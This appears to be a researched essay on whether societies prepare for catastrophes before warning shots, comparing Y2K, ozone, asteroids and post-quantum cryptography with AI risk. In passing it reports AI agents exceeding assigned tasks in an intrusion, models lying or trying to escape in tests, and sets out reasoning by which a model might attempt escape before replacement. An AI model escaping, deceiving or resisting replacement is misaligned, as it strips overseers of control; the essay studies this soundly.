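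Both interpretations go beyond the evidence, since Vance might have said the same without reading anything. No known law or order resulted from his reading. Krishnamoorthi also moved straight from rogue machines in *The Matrix* to China's push to dominate human-level AI. Politicians can fit a frightening story into what they already believe, just as legislators passed opposite gun laws after mass shootings.

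### How the scenario has held up

Unlike a film, a forecast can gain credibility by being right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

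| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

By November the scenario looked too slow on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If the estimate is right, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

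The people who wrote the scenario gave all of these grades themselves, but a wider comparison supports their general direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

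So far, though, events have tested *AI 2027*'s forecast of how fast AI improves, but not its claim that a misaligned model will deceive its makers and take over. The takeover claim is the part that would justify the most drastic measures, and someone could reject it while accepting the forecast of AI progress without contradicting any of these results.

### How much warnings change minds, and for how long

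In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. Every group remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after people read the headlines, so the results cannot show how long the extra worry lasted.

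A film's effect on behaviour may fade within a year. Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about global warming. In the two months after the release, purchases rose by 50% near cinemas that showed the film, compared with other areas. There was little sign that these buyers bought offsets again a year later. The rise in insurance purchases after a flood can last longer.

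Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinemagoers who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which the climate collapses within days. They found that the film made viewers more concerned about climate change and more eager to act, but less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. Many had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and the exaggeration may have made the real risk seem less believable. Viewers who wanted to act also did not know what to do.

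Other experiments suggest that a story can persuade people without being true. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall, and told some that it was fact and others that it was fiction. The label made no difference to how much the story changed their beliefs. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that false claims in a fictional story became more persuasive over two weeks, probably because people remembered the claims but forgot where they had read them. Readers in these experiments lost nothing by changing their beliefs, but accepting that AI might kill everyone could mean giving up profits or useful products, so people have a reason to look for flaws in the story.

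Statements by insiders may be harder to dismiss than fiction. In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warnings "jolted awake" some members of Congress, who were already working on a safety bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Senator Bernie Sanders citing the same warnings as the reason for a planned bill to ban superintelligence. The warning's own effect is hard to isolate because Sanders was already one of the most outspoken critics of AI in Congress and the Hugging Face intrusion had happened only two months before.

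### Fiction, marketing and evidence

Critics can dismiss an invented AI disaster as fiction, or as marketing for companies that want their products to seem powerful. In a response to *AI 2027*, se gyges makes both complaints, arguing that the techno-thriller parts distract from the concern for safety and that the story is a variation on OpenAI's business plan, since the leading American company absorbs its rivals' computers and staff. A hidden sales pitch is unlikely, because Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over its approach to safety and has since argued for slowing AI development. But companies do benefit when people think their models are almost all-powerful, and a sceptical official can notice this without believing in a conspiracy.

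Todd's scoring weakens the charge that forecasts of AI progress are marketing, because the supposedly self-serving forecasts were closer to the truth than the sceptical ones. Some people with no stake in exciting the public also act on forecasts. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column about the coming year rather than the AI 2027 scenario, quotes the hedge fund Bridgewater as saying it manages its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising cyberattack within a year. An investor who is wrong loses money. But hackers have attacked companies and power grids before, and forecasts of familiar dangers are easier to act on than forecasts of a machine takeover.

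The AI Futures Project has moved from prediction towards advice. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and presents this as a recommendation. It avoids one fault of *The Day After Tomorrow* by telling readers what governments should do. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

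When Kokotajlo addressed a Senate subcommittee on disaster management that September, the five-minute speech did not mention either scenario. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* instead argues from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which AI agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo objected that investigators from METR were allowed to look into only one of several such incidents, and for only six days, and compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The fictional comparison could make the point clear, but senators needed a real incident to take it seriously. They would also need better access to the companies' records to find out whether the problem was worse than they thought, as Vessey did for Reagan.

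## Dangers that were prepared for before any disaster

People repaired computers before the year 2000 without a near miss to prompt them, so societies do not prepare only after near misses. But clear counterexamples to the broader claim that some event is *necessary* are hard to find, because most dangers show some sign before they do much harm. A defender of that claim can argue that even early preparations against ozone loss and impacts from space followed a fright, citing the ozone hole and a comet that hit Jupiter.

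### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the early 1960s stored years as two digits to save memory, which cost around $1 per byte according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A computer that stored 2000 as "00" might read it as 1900 and miscalculate a pension. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most programmers assumed their software would be replaced long before it mattered.

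Congress held its first hearing on the Y2K problem in April 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* gives cost estimates from that time of $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide. Many companies then found more to fix than they had expected, and AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million. In 1998 Congress made it harder to use a company's statements about its Y2K problems against it in court, to encourage companies to share what they knew. Federal agencies eventually spent more than $8 billion, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), and Slate puts the worldwide total at $300–500 billion.

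Some computers failed before 2000 because their programs were already processing dates in that year. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued over cash registers that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. Engineers also found faults in medical devices, water and electricity systems, and runway lights. These faults hurt hardly anyone, but they proved the danger was real, and a sceptical manager could often trigger another by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody can run an equivalent test to see how a much more capable AI model would behave.

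### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, and a few other countries did the same.

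Spray can manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases at little cost, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later strengthened this to a near-total ban.

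Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the ozone hole had little influence on the Montreal Protocol, because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. Negotiators had been discussing limits before the hole was discovered, but such alarming news probably made some difference. The evidence that CFCs were to blame clearly affected what came next. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It agreed to do so only in March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too. By then it was also developing substitutes to sell.

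A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost of the Montreal Protocol at $235 billion up to 2060. Governments took the cheap measure, on spray cans, before anyone had seen any damage to the ozone layer, and took the expensive ones afterwards.

### Asteroids

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. An asteroid 1 kilometre across, much smaller than that one, hits the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. If it killed a billion people, the long-run average would be

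1,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres across passed through a point that the Earth had occupied six hours earlier. Astronomers noticed it only after it had gone past. Congress asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes, but the proposal received little money. Then, in July 1994, the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That week a House committee told NASA to plan a catalogue of large asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than 1 kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a couple of years late.

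The asteroid search cost only a few million dollars a year at first. Its budget had reached about $20 million by 2012 and roughly doubled after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. In 2022 a NASA mission that cost about $325 million crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid as a test and succeeded in changing its path.

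Asteroid defence is a poor example of acting without a warning, because many of the main steps followed a near miss or a collision. But the most influential of these events was a collision with another planet, which suggests that an event may not need to harm anyone to prompt preparation.

### Gene-splicing and blinding lasers

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest kinds of gene-splicing. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. For some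 experiments they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

No gene-splicing accident prompted these precautions. The closest event was the contamination of polio vaccine with the virus SV40. Millions of people received that vaccine in the 1950s and early 1960s, which made it easier to imagine a laboratory spreading a virus by mistake. The precautions delayed research by some months and required some spending on safer laboratories. Gene-splicing then proved less dangerous than Berg and others had feared, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly starting to develop with the same techniques.

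The ban on blinding lasers also came before any disaster. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, laser experts and military lawyers. By 1995 the US Army was about to buy a laser that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was advertising another. That October, governments adopted a protocol that bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, which had opposed a ban, changed its position a few weeks earlier and cancelled the Army's weapon.

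Before blinding laser weapons were banned, soldiers had injured their eyes in accidents with military laser rangefinders, and many people knew that poison gas had blinded troops in the First World War. Neither was a near miss with the new weapon. If defenders of the necessity claim count these events as warnings, almost no case could count against the claim, because almost any danger has a similar forerunner. The ban was also easy to accept, because few generals thought they needed the weapon and the ban allows lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporarily dazzling an enemy.

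### Replacing codes before anyone could break them

Websites, banks and governments protect messages with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could reverse the most widely used ones. No such computer existed then, and as of October 2025 the largest number that a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The American standards agency, NIST, nevertheless opened a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

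Waiting for an incident would have been a mistake, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years before everyone has switched to new codes, and *z* the number of years before somebody can break the old ones. Some secrets will leak if

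*x* + *y* > *z*

In 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for completing the switch to post-quantum cryptography. That target is nine years away. If messages sent in the old codes until then must stay secret for ten years, anyone who breaks those codes within the next 19 years will be able to read some of them too soon. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving the government's priority systems would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems.

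The switch sped up in 2026, months before anyone announced a weakness in the codes now in use. In March Google set itself a deadline of 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the deadline to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to lower estimates of how large a machine would have to be to break those codes. A 2025 estimate had already cut the requirement from 20 million quantum bits to under one million. In June President Trump signed *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order that requires agencies to protect key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031.

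AI then turned out to be a second threat to the old codes. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described how the company's researchers had used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed new signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. No system in use was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already replacing them. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break public-key encryption itself.

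On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency, which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, advised their operators to speed up the switch immediately. One reason NSA (2026) gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. It told operators to list everywhere they use vulnerable codes, buy equipment that uses the new ones, and plan to replace hardware that cannot be updated. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

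The December discoveries clearly hurried Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is too early to tell how much they will hurry everyone else. The NSA called for speed in its announcement but did not name an earlier deadline, and its rule that new national security purchases must use resistant codes from 1 January 2027 predates the discoveries. Much of the work was already done by the time of the discoveries. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the share of requests to Cloudflare's network using post-quantum encryption rose from 32% to 57% in a year. That figure covers only key exchange, and Cloudflare expects digital signatures to take much longer.

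Cryptographers spent decades preparing for a code-breaking quantum computer that did not exist, which is strong evidence against the claim that societies prepare only after a near miss. Their work also protects against a threat that few of them had in mind when they began, though it may not protect against the next one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic had separately found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The method does not break them in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Security officials therefore want systems in which engineers can easily replace the encryption again.

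### What made early action possible

| Danger | Deadline | Cost | Who had to act | Fix available at first warning | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Exact date | $300–500 billion | Millions of organisations, each for itself | Yes | Weak |
| Ozone loss | None | About $235 billion by 2060 | A small number of chemical companies, then most governments | For spray cans, but not for most refrigerators | Strong until the late 1980s |
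| Asteroids | None | A few million dollars a year at first | Mainly one space agency | For finding them, but not for deflecting them | Weak |
| Gene-splicing | None | Months of delay and safer laboratories | A few hundred laboratories | Yes | Moderate, from some scientists |
| Blinding lasers | Armies were about to buy them | A few cancelled weapons | A few states that could make them | Yes, by not deploying them | Moderate, until the United States changed its position |
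| Broken codes | Unknown, with official targets from 2029 to 2035 | $7.1 billion for American civilian agencies alone | Nearly everyone, though a few companies run much of the web | No | Weak |

Of the six dangers, only the year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, so societies can evidently prepare without one. They can also prepare when it is expensive, since the bug cost the most of the six. But a bank that repaired its computers protected itself, whether or not its rivals repaired theirs. Protecting the ozone layer required a treaty because a country that cut its use of CFCs alone would have paid the full cost and shared the benefit with everyone.

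No powerful group in the six cases had to give up something it badly wanted, at least by the time of the decisive measure. Berg's colleagues could resume most of their experiments within months, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. In the contrasting case of climate change, scientists gave an early, well-supported warning and governments signed a treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Nearly every country and industry burns these fuels, and for a long time the alternatives cost more.

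AI clearly meets one of the conditions. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they depend on chips that few factories can make. That would make a rule easier to enforce, though the number of companies will grow as training gets cheaper. There is no agreed deadline, and a developer could pass the point of danger without noticing. Nobody knows how to keep reliable control of an AI system that is smarter than its makers. Not building one would avoid the danger, but it would also mean giving up enormous profits and, many officials fear, a military advantage. A halt to AI development therefore looks more like cutting fossil fuels than like banning blinding lasers in its cost and the opposition it would face.

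Other measures, such as testing models, guarding their weights and reporting incidents, would be much easier because they cost companies little and don't take away their product. Some governments have already required parts of this by law, before any AI catastrophe. If the ozone case is a guide, governments will adopt such measures in response to a warning but may put off expensive ones until they see damage. That would be dangerous if the first clear damage were also irreversible.

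### When success looks like a false alarm

If preparation works, nothing happens, and people conclude that there was no need for it. This is called the preparedness paradox. Slate recounts that after New Year's Day 2000 passed quietly, those who had worried about the Y2K bug "slouched away in shame", and nobody looked closely at whether the money spent on fixing it had been used well.

The quiet day was in fact almost no evidence about the size of the danger. Suppose an observer thought it 50% likely that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and expected the repairs to prevent that disaster 90% of the time. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been real is

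0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The observer should move from 50% to 47%, while many people moved close to zero.

Places that did not prepare offer a better test. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States on Y2K repairs and had few serious failures, which suggests that Americans spent too much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Italians and Russians relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said the press had missed some failures abroad because people were embarrassed to admit them, according to the Deseret News. Some failures harmed people. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results.

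A House subcommittee concluded in January 2000 that the federal money spent on fixing the Y2K bug had not been wasted. Its chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private companies had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars, which their boards would never have allowed for an imaginary problem. The companies' spending is weak evidence that the repairs were needed, because boards that feared the same lawsuits and listened to the same consultants could all have overspent.

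The paradox is weaker for ozone because scientists can measure both the gases and the damage. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. At the other extreme, no measurement can show whether the Asilomar rules prevented an accident or there was none to prevent.

The paradox also makes early preparation look rarer than it is. But these six cases are on the list because somebody prepared, while warnings that were ignored and not followed by a disaster have left almost no record. The cases are therefore not evidence that warnings lead to preparation as often as events do.

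### Whether leaders act early to save themselves

The newsletter article *Warning shots* argues that politicians will act early on AI once they understand that their own lives are at stake. Its main example is nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to get rid of these weapons.

Leaders understood the danger before anyone had detonated a nuclear bomb, but they responded by building one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and the American bomb project grew from there. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project to try to prevent an arms race, but they refused.

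The disarmament talks failed over which step should come first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority had taken control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would accept being defenceless while the other might be cheating, and probably neither government fully meant its offer. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests only after the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. The American government also dug a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia to protect Congress, but not the public.

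An uncontrollable AI would differ from a bomb in ways that strengthen the argument. A bunker would probably not save anyone from it. A country's bombs do not attack it and may deter its enemies, but an AI that nobody can control is as dangerous to the country that builds it as to its rivals. A leader who was certain of this would have no reason to build one.

Few leaders are certain that building such a system would kill them. A leader who puts the risk at 5% may fear a rival's victory more. If the rival will build the same system anyway, stopping alone does little to protect that leader. Fear of death then favours an agreement only if each side believes that the other is also afraid and can check that the other has stopped.

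## What an AI incident would need to be like to prompt preparation

A visible AI incident could frighten rival governments at the same time, which might make it easier for each to believe the other was ready to stop. But not every incident would do this. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that supports halting frontier AI development, lists eight criteria an incident must meet to produce effective action. The table applies the post's reasoning to two scenarios.

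| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic made with AI's help | AI-run cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The incident could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not on a large enough scale |
| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent the worst | Uncertain | Yes, since such attacks have begun |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
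| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Yes | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's part in it is surprising |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Probably not | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Probably not | Probably not |
| Response available | A policy is ready and has well-placed advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

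Some of these criteria conflict. An early incident leaves time to act, but early AI systems may be too weak to do enough harm to shock anyone. Advocates need to explain a danger in advance to have a policy ready, but people who have heard the explanation may be less surprised when the danger appears.

Dangerous uses of AI can develop too gradually for any one event to seem sudden. Drones have hunted soldiers in Ukraine since 2024, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. According to the LessWrong post, none of the steps towards armed robots has caused global alarm. Ukraine's general staff credits the robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, so many people have reason to welcome them.

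### A pandemic made with AI's help

AI models already allow more people to try to develop a dangerous pathogen, and developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download. A resulting pandemic would be sudden and terrifying. It might not prompt preparation in time, because governments coping with mass illness would have little attention left for AI, while AI companies could continue at nearly full speed.

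The greater difficulty is proving that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and do not know where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would have to show that somebody made the pathogen and that AI gave that person important help. The pathogen might carry no trace of that help. The AI company's records might, but the company may soon delete conversations that its filters don't flag as dangerous. A filter that failed to stop the attacker would probably have failed to flag the conversation too. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

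This may be too pessimistic about cases in which the police identify the attacker. Within a week of a truck explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police announced that the driver had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. Some kinds of preparation can also go ahead during a slow investigation. Congress passed its law on emergency drugs four years before the FBI publicly named its suspect in the anthrax attacks of 2001. But Congress could prepare for anthrax without knowing who had mailed it, whereas it would have no reason to restrict AI unless it knew that AI was involved.

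Even clear proof that an attacker had used AI to start a pandemic might not turn people against AI, because scientists would be using it to look for drugs and vaccines. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines AI companies responding to such an attack by asking to build a better pandemic-defence AI. They might add that the attacker fooled the model only because the model was too stupid to notice, so smarter models would be safer.

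### A cyberattack on infrastructure

AI's involvement is easier to detect in a cyberattack. Software agents often work at a speed that gives them away, and a developer may catch someone misusing its model. But such an attack stands out less easily. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 were more sophisticated than those who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, yet the Ukrainian attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The Colonial attackers reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and Americans queued to panic-buy petrol.

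People have heard about cyberattacks for decades and seen them in films. If AI makes the attacks slightly worse every month, the public may never become suddenly alarmed. Defenders who get early access to powerful models might also fix enough flaws to prevent a very damaging attack, which would be good even though it would remove a possible warning.

A severe attack could still lead to faster AI development. When Anthropic reported an AI-run hacking campaign in 2025, it argued that the abilities the hackers had misused were also crucial for defence. If a hostile state attacked a power grid during a wider conflict, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that state.

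### Restraint as the only measure of success

The Colonial Pipeline attack did lead to preparation. Within three weeks, the agency that regulates pipeline security ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours, although officials were still writing the detailed rules at the end of 2025. If an AI-run attack led to the same measures, it would not meet the LessWrong post's backlash criterion, because neither measure restrains AI development.

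That strict standard suits people who mainly fear extinction, but it makes the framework a poor guide to whether incidents prompt preparation in general. Faster reporting and better-protected networks could save many lives in a disaster that humanity survives. Such measures can also make restraint easier later. For example, an agency that inspects AI companies for security has some of the staff and access it would need to enforce a halt.

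The framework also fits past events only loosely. COVID-19 was visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected, but the preparation that followed was disappointing. The ozone hole developed over years above an almost empty continent, yet governments banned nearly all use of CFCs, and a few chemical companies could carry out the change and eventually profit from it. Having an acceptable response available may therefore matter more than a severe shock, but it is the one criterion the post leaves out when assessing its scenarios.

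For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a draft response. The agreement would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. A draft meets only half of the criterion, which also requires advocates with enough influence to get it adopted.

### Whether to count on a warning

People who favour stricter AI rules disagree about how much incidents will help. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that pauses and compulsory oversight may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. Governments find it hard to justify acting against an abstract future danger, but after an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened.

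But an incident demonstrates only the failure that occurred. An AI cyberattack would prove that AI can break into computers. Legislators would still have to accept a forecast of what much more capable models could do before restricting them. An incident should therefore help most with measures to prevent a repeat, which is also what disease outbreaks have tended to produce.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* expects people to misread any incident they haven't been prepared for, and advises campaigners to persuade them with the evidence that already exists. Its author says that first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation was enough of a jolt, so a warning need not involve any harm for someone who already understands the danger.

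An explanation can also come after the incident. Americans were still willing to listen when the Three Mile Island inquiry reported seven months after the accident. Explaining an incident afterwards may be harder now. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another EA Forum post, expresses doubt that people can still hear a warning when algorithms show different political groups different versions of reality. But if so, campaigners who try to explain the danger in advance will face the same obstacle.

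If Anyone Builds It takes the bleakest view, arguing that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any AI that fails visibly must be much weaker. People would then learn only how to deal with weak AI. They have already shown little concern about models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and each further attempt will seem less newsworthy.

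A dangerous AI may not be able to wait until it is sure of winning. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping today and expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals. If waiting would leave its own goals with no chance, even a 5% chance is worth taking. Other models might act too early because they overestimate their abilities. Developers could therefore catch a serious attempt before any AI was able to succeed.

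Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argued in 2024 that a company might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He thought this could happen because some of the company's staff would dispute the evidence and its rivals would be pressing ahead.

If Anyone Builds It accepts that a minor disaster could still be useful to people who have prepared for one. It cites the Iraq war as a precedent, since some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and the attacks of 11 September gave them an opportunity, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. Officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way. The war also shows that a response prepared in advance can be a bad one.

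### How far sceptics expected to change their minds

Some sceptics have estimated how much a disaster would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that in April and May 2023 brought together 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with outstanding records, and 11 experts who worried about AI. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end of the project, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned experts.

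They also gave estimates that assumed certain events would happen by 2030. The most dramatic of these events was a pair of disasters caused by AI. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The table shows the median estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent on the forecast | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it does not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if it does not |
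|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 0.10% | 32% | 22% |
| Two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 0.10% | 37% | 23% |
| Two escalating disasters | 1 hour | 1.3% | 0.10% | 17% | 23% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |

Even after two disasters, the median sceptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at just 1.3%. This is still a large relative change, because it multiplies the odds by about 13. Evidence of the same strength would move someone who started at 10% to about 59%. The sceptics' final estimate was so low because they started at about 0.1%. They also gave the pair of disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening.

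Sceptics who give a low estimate may still support action. One told the researchers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone might also support strict rules to prevent a third disaster without believing that AI could end humanity.

These numbers could easily change. Each median comes from at most 11 people, and after an hour's thought the sceptics quadrupled their answer about escalating disasters and the concerned group's answer changed direction. One concerned participant put the risk after such disasters at 90%, and another at 6%. People may also be poor judges of how they will react. The concerned experts often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them became less worried during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

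A finding by testers, which need not involve any harm, would have moved the median sceptic almost as far as the two disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues looked at all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned expert. For 49 pairs, whether testers would make such a finding was the question whose answer would bring the two closest together, mainly because the concerned experts would become somewhat less worried if testers found nothing by 2030.

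### Whether a law would come in time

Even an incident that persuades everyone won't help if the law comes too late. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

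Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

The table below applies the gaps between some past events and the measures that followed to AI. For each gap, it shows the latest date an AI incident could happen and still leave governments time to put a measure in place by January 2028, roughly the deadline the shorter forecasts imply, or by January 2040.

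| Event and measure | Gap | Latest incident for January 2028 | Latest incident for January 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur shooting to national gun agreement | 12 days | December 2027 | December 2039 |
| Chernobyl to treaties on warning and assistance | 5 months | August 2027 | August 2039 |
| Cuban missile crisis to test ban treaty | 10 months | March 2027 | March 2039 |
| *Exxon Valdez* to Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | August 2026 | August 2038 |
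| Report of the ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 28 months | September 2025 | September 2037 |
| *Titanic* to Seamen's Act | 35 months | February 2025 | February 2037 |
| COVID-19 to a complete Pandemic Agreement | Over 7 years | Before 2021 | Before 2033 |

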